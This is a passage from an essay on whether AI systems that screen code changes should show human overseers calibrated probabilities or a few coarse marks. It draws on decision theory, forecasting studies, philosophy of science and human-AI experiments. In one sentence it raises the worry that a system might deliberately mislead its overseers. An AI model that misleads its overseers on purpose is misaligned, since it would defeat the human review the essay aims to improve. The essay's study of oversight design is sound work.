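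All this assumes a reader who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) finds that readers who overreact to information can be worse off with it than without it. Suppose an overseer would examine every change if the system reported nothing. They see a 4% chance of harm, react as if it were 1%, and clear the change at an expected loss of 4 instead of 2. Underreacting does less harm. If the overseer sees 1%, treats it as 3% and examines the change, they miss a small gain but are no worse off than without the number. The theorem therefore shows what a reader could gain from the probability, but only experiments can show whether people do gain it.

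### The price in accuracy

The Brier score gives a simple measure of how much information a zone discards. If a case has probability p and the system reports q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Removing the first term requires learning more about the case. The second term is the loss from reporting q instead of p. If the reader takes a mark to mean the average probability of the cases in its zone, the average loss across those cases is the variance of their probabilities.

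Suppose a zone contains equal numbers of cases at 0.05 and 0.45. Their average is 0.25, and each case is 0.20 away from it, so treating them all as 0.25 adds 0.20² = 0.04 to the expected squared error, raising it 27%, from 0.1475 to 0.1875. Pooling cases at 0.24 and 0.26 in the same way would add only 0.0001. The loss depends on how far apart the probabilities in a zone are, so a wide zone adds little error if nearly all its cases have similar probabilities.

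For the ten code changes, the loss depends on the choice of zones. If the probabilities are correct, reporting them gives an expected error of 0.117. The designer's original marks, with thresholds at 95% and 70%, raise it to 0.120. The three zones based on costs, with thresholds at 2% and 80%, raise it to 0.150, because the middle zone pools changes at 4% with changes at 65%. Yet an overseer with those costs makes the same decisions from these zones as from the probabilities.

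A small loss of accuracy can also lead to much worse decisions. Cases with a 0.1% and a 1.9% chance of being an attack both get the mark "certain: harmless", and pooling them adds less than 0.0001 to the Brier score. If a missed attack causes a loss of 1,000 and an examination a loss of 2, an overseer who sees the probabilities would clear the first case and examine the second, for a total expected loss of 3. An overseer who sees only the marks would clear both, for a total of 20. The Brier score therefore measures how much information a signal carries, but not how useful that information is to a particular overseer.

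### One set of marks for two overseers

In the earlier example, blocking a harmless change costs 10, clearing a harmful one costs 100, and an examination costs 2, which puts the undecided zone between 2% and 80%. Imagine a second overseer with the same system and the same losses, except that their reviewers are scarcer and an examination costs 5. Their zone runs from 5% to 50%. The two overseers should treat some changes differently:

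| Probability of harm | Clear | Block | Examine, first overseer | Examine, second overseer | Best for the first | Best for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 9.7 | 2 | 5 | examine | clear |
| 60% | 60 | 4 | 2 | 5 | examine | block |

No single set of three marks can be right for both overseers. On the ten changes, the first overseer's expected cost rises from 16.2 to 21.7 if they follow the second's marks, and the second's rises from 30.7 to 34.2 if they follow the first's.

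The designer could serve both overseers by splitting the scale into five zones, at 2%, 5%, 50% and 80%. Each overseer could then merge the zones they don't need to distinguish. But each additional overseer with different thresholds can add two more splits, so ten overseers might need 21 zones. A system with many kinds of user would end up reporting something close to the probability.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

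These calculations assume that the probabilities are correct. Human forecasts are not, and rounding might improve them if the last digits are mostly guesswork. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

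The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its level and recalculated the Brier score. Two levels correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. Seven correspond to scales running from "remote" to "almost certain". One version of the seven-level scale has equal levels, and the other, which the Director of National Intelligence recommends, has narrow levels at both ends. The table gives the average rise in error across questions, with the median in brackets. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of each year's participants.

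| Measure | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error before rounding | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.153 |
| Rise with seven levels, narrow ends | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Rise with seven equal levels | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 1.9% (1.2%) |
| Rise with three levels | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 11.8% (7.3%) |
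| Rise with two levels | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |

Rounding forecasts to seven levels preserves nearly all of an ordinary forecaster's accuracy, while rounding to two or three loses a good deal. The best forecasters lose far more at any number of levels. Some of their percentage losses are very large because their original errors were tiny. A forecast of 2% for something that does not happen has a squared error of 0.0004, and rounding it to 25% raises that to 0.0625. Median losses are therefore a better guide to the typical question. The placement of the levels also matters, since using narrow levels at the ends of the scale cut the superforecasters' average loss from 40.4% to 6.1%. This is relevant to code screening because almost all changes have a probability of harm close to zero.

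Rounding forecasts to the midpoint of each level exaggerates the loss somewhat. If most forecasts in the lowest of three levels are near 2%, a reader who knows this would not take "low" to mean the midpoint, 17%. Friedman and colleagues also tried rounding to the average forecast in each level and report that their findings held. An earlier version of the study, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), reports that using averages reduced the losses for most groups but left them statistically significant.

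The earlier version, which covers 764,448 of the forecasts, also gives the losses by time horizon. For forecasts made more than 83 days before a question closed, rounding to three levels raised the median error by 3.3% for all forecasters and by 21.0% for superforecasters. For forecasts made less than 29 days before, the figures were 11.7% and 312.3%, even without the near-certain forecasts of the last two weeks. Rounding thus does less damage when the future is harder to predict, but it still increases error.

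Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many levels of probability each person could use before adding more stopped detectably improving their score. The average superforecaster could use about 11. Numeracy and education made no clear difference, but an hour of randomly assigned training in probabilistic reasoning added about two-thirds of a level. These counts are probably too low for people who made few forecasts, because a small loss of accuracy is hard to detect in a small sample.

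The study measures how much information forecasts contain, not how readers use it. All the participants gave numbers, the researchers rounded them afterwards, and nobody made a decision using either version. Friedman and colleagues accept that better accuracy will not always improve decisions. They argue that analysts should not discard the difference between 70% and 80%, because nobody can know in advance when it will matter. That is a good reason to keep the number on record, but a weaker reason to show it to every reader. The study's percentages also come from human forecasts of world politics. Replacing an AI system's probabilities with three marks loses a lot of information if those probabilities are as good as a superforecaster's, but little if they are poor.

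### Rudner, Jeffrey and the seriousness of a mistake

Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about whether an expert should report a verdict or a probability. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments in their work, whether or not they notice, because they accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

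Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that acceptance requires such judgments but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to inoculate a child and a veterinarian wants to inoculate a monkey. The chance that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for those with less at stake. Jeffrey would instead give both of them the probability and let each decide. Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk* treats this as an objection to the first premise of Rudner's argument, which was later named the argument from inductive risk.

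Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and that this acceptance needs a value judgment like any other. Jeffrey replied that it is not the scientist's business to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to it. Even if they were, he argued, the view that scientists accept hypotheses would still fail.

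Rudner's rejoinder has some force against AI systems that report probabilities. A system can output 3% without anyone accepting anything, but somebody has to decide that the system is calibrated well enough to use. A developer who tests it on 200 cases instead of 500 accepts a greater chance of missing a serious error, and whether that chance is acceptable depends on the consequences of such an error. Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm before the system can give a probability of it.

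Even with these judgments, the probability is less value-laden than the mark. Both overseers in the example need a system that tells 1% from 10%, and one calibration test can serve both. A mark requires the same test and also a judgment about the cost of an examination, on which the overseers disagree. If the developer gets that cost wrong, an overseer can correct the mistake only if they have the probability.

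### Who sets the threshold

Jeffrey's argument counts mainly against a developer who sets one threshold for all customers. The developer knows best how often the system errs, but usually doesn't know how an error would affect a particular payment company or games studio. As an alternative to reporting a probability, Jeffrey allowed making a separate decision for each use. A developer can do this by asking customers about their losses and setting different thresholds for each. His argument is therefore compatible with marking cases as indeterminate, as long as the marks fit the user.

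The argument is less clear about whether the institution or the individual overseer should choose. Jeffrey's physician decides on behalf of a child who bears the risk. Similarly, an overseer of code does the work of examining changes, but the customers suffer if an attack gets through. A tired overseer who counts an examination as a loss of 5 instead of 2 will clear changes at 3% and 4% that the company would want someone to read. This is a reason for the institution to set the losses, and therefore the thresholds, when overseers act for others. Doing so can also keep overseers from applying different standards to similar changes.

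The overseer still knows things that a company-wide threshold leaves out, such as the stolen laptop or a release due in an hour. The developer could sensibly supply and test the probability, the institution could set the default thresholds, and the overseer could depart from them for a stated reason. Overseers can do this best if they see the probability, since otherwise they cannot tell how close a case is to the threshold.

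### Noisy probabilities and adjustable zones

Defenders of zones can reply that fine differences in probability may be noise. Intelligence analysts argue that a forecast should be as precise as its author can justify and no more, which *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) calls the congruence principle. The tournament offers some support. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below about 14% or above 86% to the middle of their level, the median error across all forecasters fell by 0.5%, presumably because many of those forecasts were too confident. But the superforecasters' median error on such forecasts rose by 32.2%.

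Pooling cases improves the Brier score only when the separate probabilities are poor enough. Take the cases that the system puts at 5% and 45%. If the true rates are 15% and 35%, the reported numbers are off by 10 points each, and so is the pooled figure of 25%, so pooling makes no difference. In this example, pooling helps only if the true rates are closer together than that, which means less than half of the reported difference is real.

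A designer who knows the true rates can do better by reporting 15% and 35%. The reply is therefore strongest where there is too little data to correct the numbers. With 50 past cases at a given level and a true rate of 25%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. A system with so little data can distinguish 15% from 35% but not 24% from 26%, so it should use few levels. But adding a threshold does not remove the noise. If the estimate for one change wavers between 4% and 6%, a threshold at 5% makes the label switch between "clear" and "examine" because of that small uncertainty.

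The other reply is that users can set the thresholds themselves. If the second overseer moves theirs to 5% and 50%, the marks indicate the right action for every change in the example. But the system must then compute a probability for each case, so the only remaining question is whether to display it. Hiding it still leads to worse decisions when the overseer cannot examine the whole zone. Suppose the first overseer has time to examine only three of the six undecided changes. With the numbers, they would examine those at 10%, 25% and 45%, clear the one at 4% and block the other two, for an expected loss of 17.5. With only the marks, they would have to pick three at random and block the rest, for an average loss of about 25.6. Ranking the undecided cases, or dividing the zone into a few parts, would recover some of the difference.

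If the thresholds have to stay fixed, the designer can at least publish them, along with how often cases in each zone turn out to be harmful. The mark then works as a coarse calibrated probability, and the reader doesn't have to guess what it means, as President Kennedy did in 1961. Friedman and colleagues recount that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but wrote to Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favourable odds. On the scale that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, 30% is "unlikely", which covers 20% to 45%. Kennedy would probably not have read that as encouragement, though he still could not have told whether his advisers meant 21% or 44%.

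## Whether people decide better with a few levels than with a number

Premise 3 is that overseers decide better with marks than with numbers. Given Blackwell's result, this can be true only if people misread or misuse the numbers. They often do, but it doesn't follow that a few levels would help. Two experiments have directly compared a few levels with a number, and both used calibrated probabilities, unlike the image-labelling trial, which used conformal sets. In one, loan specialists did better with two levels than with the number. In the other, much larger experiment, people checking facts did equally well with three levels and with the number.

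### How a coarser signal can help

Suppose that blocking a harmless change is as bad as clearing a harmful one and that nobody has time to examine changes further. The overseer should then block any change with more than a 50% probability of being harmful. But this overseer has skimmed the code and thinks it looks harmless, so they lower the system's probability, treating 60% as 45% and 90% as 80%, even though the system has already taken into account everything they noticed. If they see the numbers, they clear the changes at 60% and are wrong about 60% of them, when blocking would have been wrong for only 40%.

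Now suppose the system shows only "above 50%", and half of the changes with that message are at 60% and half at 90%. If the overseer's reaction to the message is the average of their reactions to the two numbers, they treat it as 62.5% and block all of these changes. Their error rate on them falls from 35% to 25%.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, use the term "disagreement regions" for the cases on which a biased reader and a rational one would act differently. Pooling these cases with neighbouring ones, on which both readers would act alike, can move the biased reader towards the right action. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows what the reader privately thinks of each case, some two-level signal always serves a biased reader better than the number. Designers rarely know what readers privately think, and without that knowledge the best single threshold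 is usually close to the one a rational person would apply to the system's output alone. This holds if a small shift in the threshold would hardly change who follows the signal, and if the people who follow it have private impressions much like everyone else's.

Pooling leads to worse decisions when the overseer knows something that the system doesn't, as in the example of the stolen laptop. A rational overseer with evidence that cut the odds of harm to a third would be wrong on 30% of these changes if they saw the numbers, and on half of them if they saw only "above 50%".

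Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, shows that coarsening information can sometimes lead a biased reader to the best possible decisions, but in other cases must sacrifice some of the information's value. Biased reading is hardest to offset in decisions where the information would be most valuable to a rational reader. This is discouraging for high-stakes oversight, where a good probability may be very valuable.

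Another argument for coarse advice doesn't depend on bias. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a person who must spend a fixed amount of effort to start reviewing a case. The best advice then focuses on whether to start, and it can group cases that lean towards opposite answers, much as "indeterminate" covers changes at 45% and 60%. This advice is best for the algorithm's provider, who shares the losses from mistakes with the person deciding, and it may suit that person less well.

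### Loan specialists with two levels

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their theory in late 2024 on 149 loan specialists in the United States with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each specialist judged 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit. For each one, they saw the size of the loan, the applicant's age, income and time in their job, and three credit scores. They earned 10 cents for approving a loan that the applicant later repaid on time or denying one that the applicant did not. Both kinds of mistake were therefore equally bad, and the rational threshold for approval was a 50% chance of repayment on time.

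Each specialist decided ten applications under each of five displays, in random order. One showed no AI output, and one showed the AI's probability of repayment. The other three showed only whether that probability was above 30%, 50% or 70%.

| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

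The 50% signal beat the probability by 4 percentage points and having no AI by 6. Adjusting for differences between the applications reduces the lead over the probability to 2.9 points. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true advantage could be quite small. The probability was not significantly better than having no AI.

The specialists' main mistake was to give too much weight to their own reading of the application. The AI had all the details they saw and many more, and once its probability was known, their judgment added nothing to the prediction of who would repay. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 82% of the time. Specialists who saw the probability were right less often, and the 50% signal closed about a third of that gap. They also took 42.6 seconds per application with the signal, about 3 seconds less than with the probability.

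This is the best evidence for premise 3, but it has two limits. First, only one threshold gave an advantage. Averaged over the three two-level displays, specialists were right 69.7% of the time, practically the same as with the probability, so picking one of these thresholds at random would not have helped on average. Second, the specialists might not have chosen well themselves. When asked which threshold they would like, many named one above 50%, although the 70% signal gave the worst results. About half of those who had earned most with a two-level signal said they would rather have the probability.

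The other limit is that a two-level signal has no undecided zone. "Above 50%" amounts to a recommendation to approve. Applied to the ten code changes, it would give a firm verdict on changes 6, 7 and 8, the three that the designer's rule marks as indeterminate. The experiment therefore shows that a plain recommendation can be better than a number, but not how the specialists would have done if the AI had marked its doubtful applications and left those to them. They would probably have done badly on those applications, since their own judgment added nothing.

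The gain also varied between people. Men gained almost four times as much from AI assistance as women, although the two groups did equally well without it, and less experienced specialists gained more than more experienced ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model to estimate that choosing the display for each specialist based on their past decisions would add another 2.5 points and change the threshold for about 45% of them. They did not measure this additional gain directly.

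### Fact-checkers with three levels

A designer can't test every possible set of levels on people, because there are infinitely many. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, last revised August 2026) instead measure a single curve, V(x), which is the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated probability of x. They assume that when a system pools several cases and shows their average probability, people respond as they would to any other case with that probability. Under this assumption, the curve predicts how accurate people will be with any set of levels.

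The shape of the curve determines whether pooling helps. In the experiment, people were right about 73% of the time when they saw that a statement had a 24% chance of being true, and about 79% of the time when they saw 81%. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy is 76%. If the system pooled these statements, it would show 52.5% for all of them, and accuracy at that point on the curve is roughly 63%, which is 13 points lower. If the curve is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points never falls below it, pooling can't raise accuracy, so the best policy is to disclose every probability in full. Where the curve is straight, pooling makes no difference.

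The curve need not be convex. People might stop checking when the system reports high confidence, and a vaguer signal could then keep them checking. Or they might distrust extreme numbers so much that they respond better to moderate ones.

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to judge whether each of 30 statements was true. The statements came from Wikipedia, some of them altered to be false, and 65% were true. Participants saw the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to each statement, adjusted to match how often such statements were actually true. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and were told after each answer whether it was right. They were right 73.5% of the time. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but people and GPT-4o did well on different statements. When the probability shown was 50%, people were right 62%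 of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by always choosing the answer with the higher probability.

The estimated curve was roughly convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity. Full disclosure should therefore be the best display. But the curve was close to three straight pieces, so three well-chosen levels should do almost as well. The best three-level version, called "Stoplight", groups probabilities into those below 40%, those from 40% to 68%, and those above 68%, and shows the average of each group (24%, 57% or 81%).

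In September 2024 they tested these predictions on new participants, who made 80,000 judgments under five policies. Under two of the policies, the system itself decided the statements it was confident about.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Three levels (Stoplight) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Full probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| System decides clear cases, people see the probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
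| System decides clear cases, people get no probability for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

The predicted figure for the full probability is the accuracy from the first stage. In the second stage, accuracy was 0.2 points higher with three levels than with the full probability, a difference well within chance. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect differences of about 1.4 points, so an advantage of 4 points, as in the loan experiment, would almost certainly have shown up. The three levels also didn't save any effort in this experiment, since participants spent the same time on each statement and consulted outside sources equally often with both displays.

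The method predicted most results well. Its largest error was for people without AI help, who did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements on which GPT-4o is confident are also somewhat easier for people, so accuracy doesn't depend only on the average probability. The error affects the estimate of how much the AI helps, but hardly affects the comparison between three levels and the full probability, because that was measured directly.

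Agarwal and colleagues displayed the three levels as numbers so that the wording of a message would not influence people. A participant who saw "57%" saw an ordinary probability, with no indication that the system had declined to answer. The experiment is therefore a good test of coarsening, but it does not test the effect of the words "certain", "possible" and "indeterminate". Colours or words might make people rely on the system more or less than the equivalent number would.

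### Why the two experiments disagree

The most likely explanation is that the fact-checkers had information the AI lacked. GPT-4o had no web access, while participants reported using outside sources for about 64% of statements. The judgments of people without AI help correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's, at 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones. Fact-checkers could combine any evidence they found with the exact probability, but the loan specialists had no additional information, so a display could only get them to follow the AI more often.

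A calculation by Agarwal and colleagues supports this explanation. If the goal were to get people to follow the AI as often as possible, rather than to decide correctly, the best signal for their own participants would also have two levels. People may therefore react to coarse signals in the same way across the experiments, which may differ in whether the task requires people to follow the AI.

The experiments also tested different numbers of levels (two for loans, three for fact-checking), so their results don't directly contradict each other. The loan participants were experienced specialists, while the fact-checking participants were members of the public, and professionals may be more inclined to discount a machine's number. Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants gave the AI nearly the right weight but trusted their own findings far too much. Of the statements participants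 called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI. Earlier work with radiologists, which Agarwal also took part in, found the opposite pattern.

Dreyfuss and Hoong add a theoretical objection to the curve. The curve works only if the average probability behind a message is all that matters, which isn't true when people and the AI rely on the same information. For example, a system might show 50% for a mixture of statements, half of them certainly true and half certainly false. A person who can see everything the system sees could classify every one correctly. If the system showed 50% because nobody could tell whether the statements were true, the same person would have to guess. Accuracy would be very different in the two cases, so no single curve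 could predict it from the number shown. In lending, where people and the AI share much of their information, a designer should test the levels directly.

An overseer of code could resemble either group. One who reads only the lines the model has already read is like the loan specialists, while one who knows about the stolen laptop or the release due in an hour is more like the fact-checkers. The two-level signal helped the loan specialists because they overruled the AI too often, and they would have decided better still if they had never overruled it, so the loan result is an awkward argument for oversight. A company whose overseers are like the loan specialists should ask what their review adds before it changes the display. Where review does add something, the fact-checking result is more relevant, and it showed no advantage for either display.

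### Letting the system decide the clear cases

The best policy in the fact-checking experiment let the system decide every statement with a probability below 33% or above 69% and left the rest to people, who saw the probability. This gave 74.9% accuracy, 2.6 points more than when people saw the probability and decided every statement themselves, and 1.6 points more than GPT-4o alone. Withholding the probability on the statements left to people lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

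This policy also has three zones, but the researchers set the thresholds without assigning a loss to an examination. At each probability, they compared people's measured accuracy with the system's and gave the case to whichever was more accurate. This provides an estimate of how often the overseer errs on cases in the zone, which a loss-based threshold requires and designers usually lack. However, the comparison counts every mistake equally. The thresholds would be different with the losses from code screening, where clearing a harmful change is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

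Part of the gain comes from how much effort people make. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when they saw a probability of 100% than when they saw 50%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this made people's own findings slightly less reliable, mainly on statements that GPT-4o rated very likely false. The loss was too small to justify hiding the numbers, but it adds to the case for not asking people about such statements.

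The value of this arrangement falls as the system improves. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with access to the web. Sol alone is right on 86.4% of the statements. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of them, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but accuracy would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. If people saw Sol's probability and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so people may have even fewer errors to correct.

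On harmless trivia questions, showing people the probability, whether coarse or fine, led to less accurate decisions than letting the system decide the clear cases without them. A company may have reasons other than accuracy to keep people involved, such as needing a person to be accountable for each decision or worrying that the system might mislead it on purpose.

### What people do with a displayed probability

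Smaller studies compare answers shown with a probability to answers shown alone. They don't test levels, but they show how well people use probabilities, and so how much levels could improve on them. If people already used probabilities well, replacing them with a few levels could only make decisions worse.

Some older studies found that people respond to displayed confidence without deciding better. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When participants were shown how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people, they relied on it more when it was more confident, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. The researchers suggest that people need enough knowledge of their own to make up for the model's errors, since doubting a wrong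 answer helps only if they can find a better one.

The format of a probability may matter too. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people, most of them young and well educated, to classify 15 photographs of skin as benign or cancerous before and after seeing an AI's answer. When the display gave the AI's confidence as a percentage, the level of confidence had no detectable effect on whether people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, even if the percentage was calibrated. When the display described the expected results in 100 similar cases, people switched more often the more confident the AI was. But the format alone may not explain this improvement, because the second display also included an extra figure. Where one group saw a confidence of 72%, the other read that the AI would call 72 of the 100 cases benign and that 51 of those would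 actually be benign. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in 44% to 61% of cases, with no significant difference between the groups.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found similar results with newer models. They used logic questions from the American law school admission test and visual puzzles, choosing items so that the AI was right on exactly 60%. On the puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for every option got 60.5% right, the highest score of the four groups with AI help but not significantly higher than that of the group that saw only the AI's answer. On the logic questions, people got 47.0% right with the probabilities and 48.5% with only the answer. Each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a difference of several points. The AI's probabilities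 may also have been poorly calibrated on these items, because the researchers selected ones it often got wrong.

On the logic questions, a written explanation from the language model raised people's accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 60% for the model alone. People with the explanation accepted more of the model's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. On the visual puzzles, explanations didn't help. A reader can check an argument about a logic question step by step, but a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to verify. An overseer reviewing code can look at the lines that a system names, so a short reason may help more than either a number or a mark.

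Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the system had decided whenever its best answer was clearly ahead of the second. The whole gain would have come from accepting more right answers. The share of the AI's errors that people corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, because people would never have seen some of those errors.

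People's response to a verdict can depend on its direction as well as its probability. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly dismiss an AI's accusations even when it is confident. If overseers react the same way when a system calls a colleague's code malicious, "95% harmful" and "95% harmless" would not influence them equally. People's confidence in their own decisions changes little with the AI's certainty. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI was certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was not.

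### Why calibration may not be enough

Better calibration doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to do better when the AI's stated confidence was skewed. It also describes an explanation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, which again concerns information that only the person has.

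Suppose a system gives 100 changes a 30% chance of harm, and 30 of them are harmful. The overseer finds 40 of the changes suspicious, based on information the system doesn't have, and 24 of those are harmful. Of the other 60, 6 are harmful. The system is perfectly calibrated, but the right probability is 60% for the suspicious changes and 10% for the rest. The display doesn't show how far to move from 30%, so an overseer who trusts their suspicion too little or too much will misjudge the risk. The proposed remedy is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the overseer's own confidence, which requires the designer to record what overseers think before they see the output.

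Levels don't solve this problem, because the overseer would still have to decide how much weight to give the suspicion. To help with either display, a designer has to measure how people's own judgments relate to the system's.

### Whether practice corrects misreading

If people learn to read a system's numbers with experience, a poor result in a one-hour experiment is weak evidence about an overseer who has used the system for a year. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people learn this way, using 200 participants and a simulated AI that was right half the time. On each of 50 trials, participants saw the AI's answer to a visual question and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly. The question had no real answer, so the confidence was the only clue. Each participant used one of four versions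 of the AI.

| Version | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher confidence means more errors) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for a system that was consistently overconfident or underconfident, and ended up as accurate as those with the standard version. The reversed scale was much harder. In that group, 44% of participants were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. According to the researchers' model of the learning process, these people had stopped paying attention to the system's confidence instead of learning to read it backwards.

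This weakens one argument for levels. If people can correct for a distorted scale within 50 cases, a designer doesn't have to hide the scale to protect them from it. But the task was easier than it looks, because the simulated AI's confidence was so closely tied to its accuracy that an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time. Even in the standard version, answers with a stated confidence of 70% were almost always right, calculating from Li and Steyvers's distributions. Participants only had to learn where to put a single cut-off, while an overseer choosing among three actions may need to learn the difference between 70% and 80%.

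The immediate feedback matters even more, because people who oversee code rarely get it. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder without prompt feedback, and they note that their participants had no judgment of their own to combine with the AI's. Without feedback, people may need to be told that the confidence scores are too high or too low. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most participants recognised this when they had help judging how far to trust the system. They then trusted the AI's predictions less, as well as its confidence scores, so a warning about the scores can also make people distrust good answers.

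Overseers would also have to learn from experience how often a mark like "certain" is wrong, unless they are told, and serious errors under that mark should be rare. If one in 200 "certain" verdicts is wrong, an overseer will usually see no errors in the first 100, even after learning whether each verdict was right. This is another reason to publish how often each mark is wrong.

### The words on the marks

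*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that earlier research found verbal expressions more natural for people and numbers more precise and less ambiguous. In the paper's own experiments, models trained to express their uncertainty in either form got similar results, with a slight advantage for numbers. A designer can therefore choose mainly by what suits the reader, rather than by what is easier for the model.

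The word "possible" is a poor choice for the middle mark. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a review by Mosteller and Youtz of 20 studies covering 52 expressions of probability. People broadly agreed on what most of them meant, but "possible" was the notable exception. One reader may take "possible: harmless" to mean that the change is probably harmless, and another that it might be. Some standard scales in medicine and intelligence work use the word successfully, but they place it in a fixed order between "unlikely" and "likely", so readers can tell roughly what it means. In the code-screening example it stands for 70% to 95%, much higher than its place on those scales suggests. "Probable" or "check this answer" would be safer.

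Researchers could easily design a direct test of the words. They could repeat the Stoplight comparison with the same statements and cut-offs, but show one group "probably false", "undecided" and "probably true" and the other 24%, 57% and 81%. Both groups would have the same information, so any difference in accuracy would come from the words. The test would have to be large, since Agarwal and colleagues used about 16,000 judgments for each policy to detect a difference of 1.4 points.

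## Graded alarms and the operator's attention

In the loan and Stoplight experiments, people had one case in front of them and nothing else to do. Many overseers have other work as well. A pilot or control-room operator looks at a monitoring system only when it alerts them, and a programmer who screens code changes usually has their own code to write. The display therefore affects which cases they look at as well as what they decide. Since the 1980s, researchers have run experiments on people in this position to compare alarms with two, three or more levels. None of the experiments below showed people a probability for each case, so they can test whether a middle level is better than a plain alarm, but not whether it is better than a number, and premise 3 requires it to be better than a number.

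### Why operators stop responding

Suppose a binary alarm, which either sounds or stays silent, sounds for 95% of dangerous events and 5% of normal cases, and that 1% of cases are events. Out of 10,000 cases, it sounds for 95 of the 100 events and 495 of the 9,900 normal cases, so only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are true. If one case in 1,000 were an event, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be true. Silence is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 9,410 silent cases are events.

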